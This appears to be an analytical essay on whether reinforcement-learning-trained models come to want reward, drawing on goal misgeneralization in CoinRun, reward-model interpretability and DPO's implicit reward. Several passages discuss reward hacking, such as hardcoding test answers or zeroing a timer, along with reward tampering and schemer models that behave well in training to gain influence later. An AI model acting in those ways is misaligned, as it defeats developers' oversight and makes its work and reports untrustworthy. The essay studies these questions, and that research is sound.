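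Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans who mostly care about other things. Turner uses this example to answer the common objection that training selects for high reward, so it should select for agents that want high reward. If a robot earns its reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything, and an agent in the real world that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

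Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, makes a similar case with fewer assumptions about what goes on inside the network. A model acts, a separate program calculates how good the actions were, and gradient descent changes the model's weights. No step gives the model anything. Ringer therefore compares training to selective breeding rather than to the usual example of a dog that learns to sit for biscuits. A breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the rest will end up with dogs that sit on command without having given any of them a biscuit.

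A model could learn to want reward without ever seeing it. Ringer concludes that this obviously won't happen, because the model never sees the reward. But people also want things they will never see, such as being well remembered after they die, and a model that has read about reinforcement learning can represent a score that nobody shows it.

The argument helps with the common worry that models will become deceptive because they want reward and deceiving raters earns it. Ringer separates two ways training could produce deception. It might strengthen misleading answers without giving the model any goal, or it might favour a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the raters' approval. The first model resembles the Radioman who just reaches for the switch, and would probably keep misleading people in familiar ways. The second would try new ways when the old ones stopped working.

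### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the team moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and kept going to the far right.

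On the training levels, a reward for reaching the right-hand end would always have matched the reward for collecting the coin. The rewards therefore didn't favour one goal over the other, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its reward function would have wrongly concluded that it wanted coins.

Small changes to the training levels strongly affected whether the agent learned to seek the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated the original result and then spread coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. Their agent learned to seek coins anywhere. The reward function was the same for the agents that sought coins and the agents that ran past them.

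The number of coins an agent collects is also a poor guide to whether it is trying to get them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right got the coin 55.5% of the time, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level it got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

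"Running right" is still an interpretation of the agent's behaviour. The agent might have been heading for a tall wall, for example, though Langosco and colleagues ran further tests and found more support for the direction than for the wall. They also propose a formal way to distinguish an agent with a goal from one following a routine. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed policy with no goal. The agent has the wrong goal if the first probability is higher on average and the agent still earns little of the intended reward. They could calculate this explicitly only in a small grid world, so the claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal rests on a looser judgement about its behaviour.

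In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the team supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the spare keys were worthless and collecting them delayed its rewards. It behaved as if it had come to want the keys for their own sake, although it had never been rewarded for collecting them.

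### A model that already knows what reward is

The agents in these games were small networks with no concept of reward, so training could not have made them want it. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on a lot of text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. This undermines Turner's second premise, because some of the model's early reasoning may well be about how its answers will score.

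Suppose a model writes code that is scored by a set of tests. In 1% of attempts, the model works out what the tests probably check. These attempts pass 90% of the time, and the others pass 50% of the time. If each round of training reproduces the mix of reasoning found in the passing attempts, the odds that the model thinks about the tests grow by a factor of 1.8 per round. After eight rounds, it does so in more than half of its attempts. This can happen even if the model never receives anything from the tests. Turner described a similar route in 2022, in which someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes more likely to act on thoughts about reward.

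The same calculation applies to any other habit that helps. If rereading the user's request also raised the pass rate to 90%, training would strengthen careful reading just as quickly. Thinking about the tests has a special advantage only where passing them differs from doing what the user asked, though it may also help on a wider range of tasks. Turner acknowledged that if an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, every task could reinforce thoughts about reward, while thoughts about rhyme would only be useful for the sonnets.

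Some systems pursue reward by design. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of where each action leads and another of how much reward to expect in each state. It looks ahead a fixed number of steps and takes the first action of the sequence with the most expected reward. If someone edited the reward table so that a lever was worth more than a coin, R-Max would head for the lever at once. The CoinRun agent has no such table, so R-Max seems to pursue reward in a way that the CoinRun agent doesn't. In a note he added to his essay in 2023, Turner says it is about policy-gradient methods that don't use this kind of planning.

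A planner that predicts reward doesn't necessarily want the reward signal itself. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes imagines a planner with desires and a demon that edits them. When something turns out to be more or less rewarding than the planner's desire for it would predict, the demon adjusts that desire to match. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it adjusts the desire for whatever the planner happens to be thinking about.

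Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that candy predicts certain rewards. When she is older, she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same rewards. She doesn't start to crave the signals, because her desire for candy already predicts the rewards correctly and the demon has nothing to correct. Byrnes thinks an artificial planner could end up with some desire for reward alongside other desires, as most people seem to. He also points out that the planner and demon together form a reward-maximising system, which may explain why people disagree about what "the agent" wants.

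Turner revised his view in December 2025. He withdrew an argument that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, before a system knew enough about reward to seek it, because he had not appreciated that language models would know about reward from the start. He also thought models might pick up the idea from their training data that clever AIs always seek reward, and then behave that way. And he thought someone could probably create a reward optimiser on purpose, because giving models the priorities developers choose had turned out to be easier than he expected.

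Turner held that ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't spontaneously produce a system that wants reward. When a model passes a test by writing the expected answers directly into its code, he calls this specification gaming, because the model has found an unintended way to complete the task and may not care about the score. Others often call it reward hacking and conclude that the model wants reward. A model that mentions getting "higher reward" in its written reasoning may value reward for its own sake, but it may also be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, copying what it has read about AIs, or treating reward as a means to something else.

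The distinction between gaming a task and tampering with the reward is sometimes hard to apply. If a model has to make a program run as fast as possible and overwrites the timer so that it always reads zero, its action could count as either.

Turner's best evidence was that when Anthropic tried to lead its Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This fits his view, but it would also fit a model that wants high scores and thinks that tampering is forbidden. His prediction is also hard to refute. A model would have to choose more reward without the task over the task without the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks and without instructions to maximise reward, and would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Developers would have reason to worry about a model that cared about its score enough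 to cheat on some tests, even if it cared more about other things and so didn't meet this standard.

### Different motives, the same rewards

The behavioural selection model, from December 2025, is a more general way to think about which motives training will produce. It treats a system's motivations as patterns that gain or lose influence depending on whether training reinforces the behaviour they lead to. To predict what a trained system wants, one asks which motives would have led it to act in ways that earned high rewards, and there is usually more than one.

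Three coding models could pass every test in training and still want different things. One might want to write programs that work, and another might want high scores. The third might want to gain influence later and behave well in training because it expects that to help. A model of this third kind is called a schemer.

| Motive | Why the model writes code that passes | What it does if it learns that the tests miss something the user asked for |
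|---|---|---|
| The intended result | Working code usually passes | Does what the user asked anyway |
| Reward | Passing earns a high score | Leaves it out if that is easier |
| Influence later on | Passing makes it more likely that developers will use the model | Whatever it thinks will help it get deployed |

As long as the tests check everything the user asked for, all three models earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't distinguish them.

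Equal rewards don't make the three equally likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) discusses models, including reward-seekers, that seek whatever makes training favour their behaviour. Such a model has a single goal that applies in every context, so every task can reinforce it. A schemer also has a single goal, but it needs the extra reasoning that it should seek reward only because doing so serves its long-term goal, and stop when it doesn't. If training never calls for stopping, that part of the reasoning might disappear and leave a model that simply seeks reward.

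This is a conjecture, and breadth also favours a motive to do what the user asks, since that applies to every task too. The model's starting point also matters. A commenter on *Models Don't "Get Reward"* cautions against thinking of gradient descent as just selecting a model that does well from all possible models. Training changes one existing network in small steps. If that network already tends to follow instructions, it may earn high rewards by getting better at following them, and training may never have to build a new motive.

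"Wanting reward" is also ambiguous. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* distinguishes a model that wants a grader to give it a high score from one that wants training to reinforce its behaviour. Developers could satisfy the first by having the grader record a high number, but the second would want them to change its weights. High scores and weight changes occur together during training, so the rewards don't distinguish the two models either.

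### If a desire is a kind of reward

The reward theory of desire, which Timothy Schroeder proposed and later developed with Nomy Arpaly, seems to connect reward directly to wanting. It holds that to desire something is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward, meaning something that drives learning. A review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the reasoning. In ordinary speech, to reward someone is to give them something they desire, while in reinforcement learning theory, a reward is what produces a certain kind of learning. If these are the same thing, and if "desire" refers to something whose nature we can discover, as chemists discovered the nature of gold, then we can use learning theory to find out what desires are.

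In animals, the same brain system may be responsible for both learning from reward and wanting it. Machine learning engineers borrowed the word "reward" for a number in an update rule, and their use of the word doesn't imply that a system trained with that number wants it.

Pober explains Arpaly and Schroeder's theory with their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan makes the right step and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, which makes him more likely to step that way again, then he desires the smile or, more plausibly, something it signifies, such as her approval. The desire persists between dances because it is a lasting feature of his reward system, which is organised so that representing her approval would contribute to such a signal.

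Pober thinks a creature's desires depend on the rewards it expects rather than the ones it receives. In a 1992 experiment, monkeys learned to press a lever for apple juice when a light blinked. At first their dopamine systems became more active when the juice arrived, but once they had learned the task, this happened when the light blinked. Pober argues that a desire must be a state of the system that predicts reward, because it has to motivate the monkey before it gets the juice. Pober's view and the original theory differ about a man who has loved a chocolate bar since childhood, then buys one and finds it far too sweet. On Pober's view he did want the bar, while on the original theory he must have wanted something else and been wrong about whether the bar would provide it.

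On both versions of the theory, the reward system is part of the creature that has the desires, and it works from that creature's own representations. In CoinRun, by contrast, the game's code checks whether the agent has touched the coin, and the agent gets the reward even if nothing in its network represents coins. So the reward function alone doesn't show that the agent treats coins as rewards in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense.

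The reward theory gives us no reason to think that a trained policy desires coins, even if the larger system that trained it did. A defender of the shortcut could count the agent, the game's scoring code and the training program as one system. That system responds to coins with learning signals, and perhaps it desires them. After training, though, developers keep the policy and switch the rest off, so the policy no longer learns from anything.

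The agent itself contains something closer to a brain's reward system. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which learns to predict future reward. The critic plays roughly the role that Pober assigns to desire. But in CoinRun, the two learned different proxies for the coin. The critic assigned high value to a location, while the actor moved in a particular direction. Neither proxy matched the reward function, and someone who took the critic's predictions to be the agent's desires could mispredict where the actor would go.

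### Goals that come from a history of learning

Butlin offers an account of goals that doesn't need the reward to be present after training. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, which counts a bird's pecking at red pellets as an action if the bird pecks because it has learned to respond to them. Butlin objects that the theory would also count AlexNet, a network that learned to label pictures, as an agent, even though its labels had no effect on which picture came next. He proposes that a system is an agent only if its learning is sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs and serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

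He illustrates this with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from taking each action in each state. After each step it adjusts its estimate for the action it took according to the error

$$R + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

R is the immediate reward, $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate for the action, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the next state, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose all the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update removes the whole error. A system moves from a hallway into a room, where opening a box earns 10. After it opens the box, its estimate for that action becomes 10. The next time it enters the room from the hallway, its estimate for entering rises to 9, although entering itself earns nothing. It will now go into the room even if it could earn 3 immediately in the hallway.

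According to Butlin, a system trained on a reward has a goal because we can explain its actions by their tendency to increase reward over an episode. This resembles a common view of biological functions, on which the heart's function is to pump blood because that is why natural selection preserved hearts. A heart that stops pumping still has that function. Similarly, a trained system remains an agent after developers freeze its weights, since its outputs still result from the same kind of learning.

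By this standard, the policy with two logits has no goal if its choices don't affect what it faces next. A language model trained only to predict text isn't an agent either, because during training its predictions don't change the words that come next. Reinforcement learning could make it an agent, since each word it writes becomes part of its next input and the reward depends on the whole answer.

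Butlin's account doesn't let us work out what such a system wants from its reward function. In his sense, goals are standards for judging what a system does, and a system can fail to meet them every time. We can therefore say that the CoinRun agent failed at its goal when it ran past the coin, but this doesn't imply that the agent was trying to get the coin. Butlin explicitly distinguishes having a goal in this sense from having a goal in mind, and from behaving in a goal-directed rather than a habitual way.

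Butlin considers a system that learns from examples of correct outputs to imitate another system trained with rewards. He holds that the imitator isn't an agent, because its own learning wasn't sensitive to the effects of its actions. On this view, even a perfect imitator would lack the original's goal, though it would do the same thing in every situation. Goals that depend on how a system learned therefore can't help predict what it will do once its weights are fixed.

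*Two notions of a goal* (2025), a reply to Turner, gives reward a larger role in systems that never stop learning. It distinguishes the states an agent pursues from the measure of success by which it learns to pursue them, and treats reward as a measure of success. An agent that has stopped learning just pursues the states it has already learned to pursue, but one that is still learning also has to weigh those states against the chance of finding something better. The essay argues that we can't explain this trade-off unless the agent is in some sense optimising reward.

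A delivery robot that keeps learning might try an unfamiliar street because it could be faster. If its owner began to reward it for using quiet streets, it would gradually change its routes, while a robot that had stopped learning would keep to its old ones. This adaptation doesn't show that the robot wants the reward, because the policy with two logits would also adapt if its rewards changed and its updates continued, and nothing in it represents a reward. One way to test whether the robot wants the reward is to tell it about the new rule before it has earned anything under it, and see whether it starts using quiet streets.

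## What a reward model's scores show

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. This suggests a quick argument that it has no motivations, since a motivation favours some actions over others and a reward model has no actions to choose from. At most, its scores could reveal an evaluative belief, meaning a representation that an answer is good or that raters would like it.

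The conclusion seems right for ordinary reward models, but the argument relies too much on the output being a single number. A paralysed patient who can only blink can still show what she wants by blinking differently depending on what she thinks a blink will do. A number could show a motive in the same way. Suppose a reward model gave an essay praising vegetarianism a score of 2, but a 5 whenever it was told in the prompt that the scores would train a popular chatbot. If it also lowered its scores for essays against vegetarianism in those cases, it would look as if it were trying to spread vegetarianism.

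The better reason to doubt that reward models do this is how developers train them. Training fits the scores to raters' choices, and the scores don't affect what the network reads next, so training never favours a score for its effects. A reward model isn't an agent by Butlin's standard, which requires learning that is sensitive to the effects of a system's outputs.

A high score may not even show that the reward model "believes the answer is good", since its scores only predict what raters will choose. If raters consistently choose an appealing false answer over a dull true one, training raises the false answer's score, and developers count this as an improvement in accuracy because the scores now better match the raters' choices.

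### When the judge can also act

Developers also use ordinary language models as graders by asking them to rate or compare answers. In 2024, Wang, Xiong and colleagues published a comparison of their reward model ArmoRM with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, used as a grader, on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a grader ranks the better of two answers higher. GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.3 and ArmoRM scored 89.0. But GPT-4 Turbo can also write answers with the same weights, so the argument that a grader's outputs are too limited to display a motive does not apply to it.

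Generalizable reward models are an intermediate case. They keep the part of the original language model that produces text, and their training preserves its ability to write. The model then uses the same internal activations to produce both scores and text.

A judge can have motives if it shares weights with the model that acts, but its ratings needn't express them. A restaurant critic may sincerely give her highest ratings to dishes she never cooks at home. One set of weights can also behave quite differently in the two roles. In *DelegationBench*, a Gemini model chose to ask the user first far more often when judging an action than when carrying out the task.

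Suppose a developer has a model write ten drafts and score each one, and a small program sends the user the draft with the highest score. The model's scores affect which draft the user gets, but it is the program that acts on them. If the developer changes one line so that the program sends the draft with the lowest score, the user will get the worst draft even though the model scores them as before. The model would show a motive of its own if it learned of the change and began giving its best draft the lowest score.

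A high rating from such a judge could also be a prediction of the developer's opinion, or an attempt to make a particular answer win. An experimenter could tell these apart by keeping the answers fixed and varying what the judge believes its ratings will do. If the ratings change, the judge may only be taking more care when more depends on them, so the experimenter would also need to check whether the changes consistently favour one result.

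### Scoring every possible word

For an ordinary reward model, researchers can do something that would be impossible with a person and ask for its opinion of every answer up to a certain length. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, call this exhaustive token search. Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes, and include whole words, parts of words, emoji and bits of computer code. The search works as follows:

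1. Choose a prompt that calls for a very short answer with a clear positive or negative slant, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Attach each token in the model's vocabulary to the prompt as a complete answer. There are about 128,000 of them for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma.
3. Run the reward model once on each answer and record the score.
4. Sort the tokens by score and inspect the two ends of the list.

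The search covers every one-token answer, but this approach is impractical for longer texts because Llama 3's vocabulary allows over 16 billion two-token answers alone. For those, the team used an optimisation method that looks for high-scoring sequences without trying them all.

The items with the highest and lowest scores are often strange. One small Gemma-based model gave high scores to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. It gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. A Llama-based model from the same developer gave its lowest score to a fragment of programming code, with "homosexuals" just above it. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear too often in the rejected answers in the training data, and that reward models therefore learn to give the words themselves low scores.

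The scores rate how well a word answers a question, so these lists don't rank things from best to worst. A low score doesn't distinguish a useless answer, such as the code fragment, from a hateful one. When the team asked for the *worst* thing ever instead, the rankings didn't simply reverse. Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, while a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

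The scores also partly reflect how common a word is. In most of the ten reward models, more frequent words scored higher on every prompt. After the team controlled for how positive or negative the words were, more frequent words still scored higher in eight of the ten models for the "worst thing" prompt, but in only two for "best thing".

The team compared the reward models with people using a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a reward model and the visitors was 0.29. Ignoring ties, they ranked about 65 pairs in 100 in the same order, compared with 50 expected by chance. Two different reward models agreed on about 78. Some of the disagreement with visitors comes from the website, which showed pictures and let people answer according to personal taste. But the models' top-ranked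 items also differed. Five models ranked unconditional love first, one ranked the sports bra first, and ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first, so even reward models with similar training aren't interchangeable.

### What a reward model inherits

In the study that contrasted "Love" with "Freedom", Christian and colleagues measured how much of a reward model's ranking comes from the language model it was built on. They took two word lists from psychology, one of agency words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "ability", and one of communion words about relationships, such as "family" and "friendship". They then used ten leading reward models to score these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

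On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words (about achievement) higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words (about relationships) lower. On the negative questions the pattern reversed. The differences were of medium size, about 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups still averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

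Comparing these ten models doesn't isolate the effect of the base model, because they also differ in size and come from several developers. Three of the four built on Gemma have 27 billion parameters, while none of those built on Llama has more than 8 billion. The team therefore trained its own reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, using identical preference data and settings, and repeated the token search every 1,000 steps.

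The gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first four snapshots, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference. But reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close their gap with Llama's. A gap between Gemma and Llama also remained in generalizable reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training is designed to preserve much of the original network.

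The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, before any training on preferences. At that stage, a high probability for "freedom" is a prediction about text. Reward-model training starts from that network, and some of the prediction carries over as a higher score. Part of the reason for the higher score is therefore that one company's pretrained model gave the word a higher probability than the other's did, so the score alone doesn't show that the reward model values freedom or that such a value came from the raters.

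### When the score follows something other than its label

A reward model can predict raters' choices well for the wrong reason. In an example from *RRM* (2024), if the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of comparisons, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Its developers may call its scores "helpfulness" and see good results on tests with the same bias.

What a score tracks is easier to check in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that estimate the probability that a worked solution is correct. They altered the input and measured how much the score changed. Removing the question changed the score relatively little, but removing the working and keeping only the final answer changed it a great deal.

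They also used the scores to pick the best of several solutions. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four sets of maths problems.

| What the reward model read | Qwen model (7 billion parameters), best of 16 | Llama model (1 billion), best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| The question and the solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| The solution alone | 66.1 | 32.2 |
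| The solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

The reward model kept most of its benefit when the problem was removed from its input. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, which is different from understanding whether it solves the problem.

The title somewhat overstates the evidence. A solution usually repeats the important parts of its question, so if a pupil writes that 12 boxes of 8 pens make 96 pens, a teacher can mark the sum without seeing the worksheet. The team also found that changing the numbers in the question changed the scores most, and treated this as sensitivity to consistency. But if the worksheet asked about boxes of 9 pens, the pupil's answer is wrong, and a good marker should lower the score.

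Pairing a solution with an unrelated question generally changed the reward models' scores less than altering the numbers did, even though a solution to an unrelated problem is at least as wrong as one with the wrong numbers. With the Qwen model, the reward model picked slightly better solutions than the baseline while reading the wrong questions, which suggests that it was responding to signs of careful work. These were fairly small reward models that scored only mathematics, so the results may differ for honesty or kindness, where a response's own text gives a grader less to check.

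ArmoRM seems to avoid the problem because it gives 19 separate scores, with names such as "honesty", "is safe" and "code readability". According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), its developers froze the weights of an existing reward model and fitted a layer on top to predict ratings from several datasets. Another component uses the prompt to set how much each score, or head, counts towards the total.

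Each head is named after the ratings the developers fitted it to. Two heads are called "helpfulness" because two datasets had ratings with that name. In the developers' own demonstration, a user asks for synonyms for "beautiful", and the head with the largest weight in the total is "code complexity", although the exchange involves no code. The second largest weight is negative and belongs to "verbosity". The heads still came fairly close to the human ratings on this example, predicting 2.8 for helpfulness where the rater had given 3, and 1.3 for verbosity where the rater had given 2. So a head can predict ratings of a quality reasonably well and still influence the total for reasons that its name doesn't explain.

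To test whether the honesty head tracks honesty, an auditor would need pairs of answers that differ only in honesty. Ordinary preference data rarely has such pairs, because the answer raters prefer tends to be clearer, safer and more accurate at the same time. A head that predicts raters' choices on ordinary data may therefore be tracking one of the other qualities, while a head that tracks honesty may still fail to predict them because the raters chose for some other reason.

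Looking inside the network helps less than one might hope. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on reward models' internal activations to test whether the activations encode six qualities. The classifier separated helpful from unhelpful answers 66.0% of the time on the reward model that ArmoRM was built from, compared with 63.2% on a baseline reward model built on a Llama 3 chat model of the same size. Some of the higher figures are hard to interpret. Five quite different reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as one would expect if their classifiers had given every answer the same label.

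*reward-lens* (2026) tracks the difference between two answers' scores through the network layer by layer. In one widely used Llama-based reward model, the difference reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through. In ArmoRM it reached that point earlier, and the point varied much more between pairs of answers. Knowing where a preference forms doesn't identify what the model prefers, because a preference for length could form in the same layers as a preference for honesty.

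### From the reward model to the policy

A developer may establish that a reward model gives higher scores to honest answers. To conclude that a policy trained on those scores will be honest, the developer must also assume that the policy produced the relevant answers during training, that training went far enough, and that what the policy learned matches what the reward model was scoring.

The score a reward model gives an answer can affect training only if the policy produces that answer. As Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, training applies the reward model only to the policy's outputs on the training prompts. Suppose a policy has a one in ten million chance of answering "sonder" to the question about the greatest thing ever. If training asks the question 100,000 times and this chance stays the same, there is a 99% chance that the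 word never appears and its high score has no effect. Exhaustive token search finds such answers because it tries every token, however unlikely a policy is to write it.

Even ideal training doesn't necessarily make the highest-scoring answer the most common one. Training limits how far a policy can move from its starting point, so its original probabilities still affect its answers. One Llama-based reward model gave "Freedom" 3.27 and "Love" 2.67, a difference of 0.6. If a policy initially produces "Love" ten times as often as "Freedom", and β, the strength of the training, is 1, the ideal trained policy still produces "Love" about five and a half times as often. The order reverses only when β is above about 3.9. Christian and colleagues expect trained policies to reflect the top-scoring tokens most, but this depends on how likely the policy was to produce each token before training.

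Training can also be too slow to get close to the ideal. A hypothetical example has two reward models and a policy that gives honest and flattering answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish.

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Half the time | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Flattering | Half the time | 0.88 | −0.10 |
| Gibberish | Almost never | −1.00 | 1.00 |

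Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, and model 2 gets two of the three wrong. But model 1 assigns nearly equal scores to the answers the policy actually gives. In a policy with one logit for each answer and a learning rate of 1, an average first update from model 1 raises the probability of an honest answer from 0.50 to 0.5025, while one from model 2 raises it to 0.62.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. What matters is the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers a policy is likely to give. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

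$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

so it grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. In the example, the variance is 0.0001 for model 1 and 0.25 for model 2. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be an arbitrarily slow teacher compared with one that gets almost every pair wrong. This second proof covers only simplified policies with a separate adjustable number for each answer, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the role of variance. In some cases, a policy did better when it trained on an imperfect reward model than on the true reward.

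A reward model's effect therefore depends on the policy it is used to train. A policy that often wrote gibberish would quickly learn to stop if trained with model 1, but would still be about as likely to flatter as to be honest. Training it with model 2 would go very badly. Nobody could predict either result from the reward models' accuracies.

In their probing study, Wang and colleagues found that reward models whose activations encoded the six qualities better also tended to produce better language models after reinforcement learning. This is evidence that something useful carries over to the language model's behaviour, but it doesn't show what the language model has learned.

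If a reward model gives high scores to corrections of popular misconceptions, a policy trained on those scores may learn to tell users the truth, or it may learn to contradict any claim that sounds like a myth. The two policies would earn much the same scores if nearly every surprising claim in training is false. But if a user remarks that bananas are berries, which botanists accept, the second policy would contradict the user, even if the reward model would give that reply a low score.

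A policy's answers can match a reward model's scores even if the policy learned nothing from them. Developers may build both from the same language model, in which case both inherit its leanings. If a Llama-based policy answers "freedom" and a Llama-based reward model scores "freedom" highly, the policy might have given that answer anyway. A developer could check by training two copies of the policy, one with the Llama-based reward model and one with a Gemma-based one. If both copies still answer "freedom", the scores probably weren't responsible. If only the first does, the choice of reward model made the difference, but the policy may have learned only to use the word. To test whether it learned more, the developer could ask both copies to help write the rules for a boarding school and compare how much freedom the rules give pupils.

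## Inferring a reward from what a model does

A reward model's scores come from a separate network, so they are at best indirect evidence about the policy. A more direct approach is to work out which reward would make the policy's behaviour the best choice. Economists similarly infer what people value from what they buy. With a language model the calculation can be very short, because a researcher can read off the exact probability the model gives to any answer.

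### The implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model. They start from the usual aim of RLHF:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Unlike in the earlier formula, β multiplies the penalty here, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, π_ref. The KL term is the policy's average value of log(π/π_ref), so the whole expression equals

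$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This is highest when the policy's probabilities are proportional to the denominator. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues then run the formula backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

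$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer has the higher reward. The first term is the implicit reward.

Suppose β is 0.1 and a policy gives answer A a probability of 0.20 and answer B 0.05, while the reference model gives them 0.05 and 0.10. A is then four times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and B is half as likely. A's implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.139, and B's is 0.1 × ln 0.5, or −0.069. From this gap of 0.208, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will choose A about 55% of the time.

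Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the raters' choices. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the implicit reward ranks the two wrongly. The paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise describes DPO as learning a reward model at its core. This is a fair description of the training method, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim about the trained model's motivations.

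Comparing the same policy with a different reference model, which gives A a probability of 0.40 and B 0.01, changes A's implicit reward to −0.069 and B's to 0.161. This reverses their order, although the policy has not changed.

The formula works for any policy, however it was produced, and for any reference that gives some probability to every answer the policy might give. With β still at 0.1, a loaded die that lands on six half the time has an implicit reward of 0.11 for sixes relative to a fair die. The two-logit policy represents no reward, but after its first update it has an implicit reward of 0.04 for A and −0.06 for B relative to the policy before that update. Since every policy has an implicit reward, having one is not evidence of a motive.

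An implicit reward measures how one model's probabilities differ from another's, so it can help show what a stage of training made more likely. But it can miss obvious tendencies that the policy already had before that stage. For example, Yang and colleagues' small models were already nearly as sycophantic before the preference stage as after it. If the reference is the model from just before that stage, the implicit reward will probably be only slightly higher for flattering responses, even though the policy flatters readily.

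The implicit reward also depends on exact wording. "You owe £40" and "The bill comes to £40" tell a customer the same thing, but a model that has become more likely to use the first phrase gives it a higher implicit reward. A motivation is directed at a result, so a model motivated to inform the customer would treat the two phrases as equally good.

### Working back from a series of choices

DPO's formula treats a whole answer as one choice, but inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) handles behaviour that unfolds over many steps. IRL starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given and the goal is to find behaviour that earns a lot of it.

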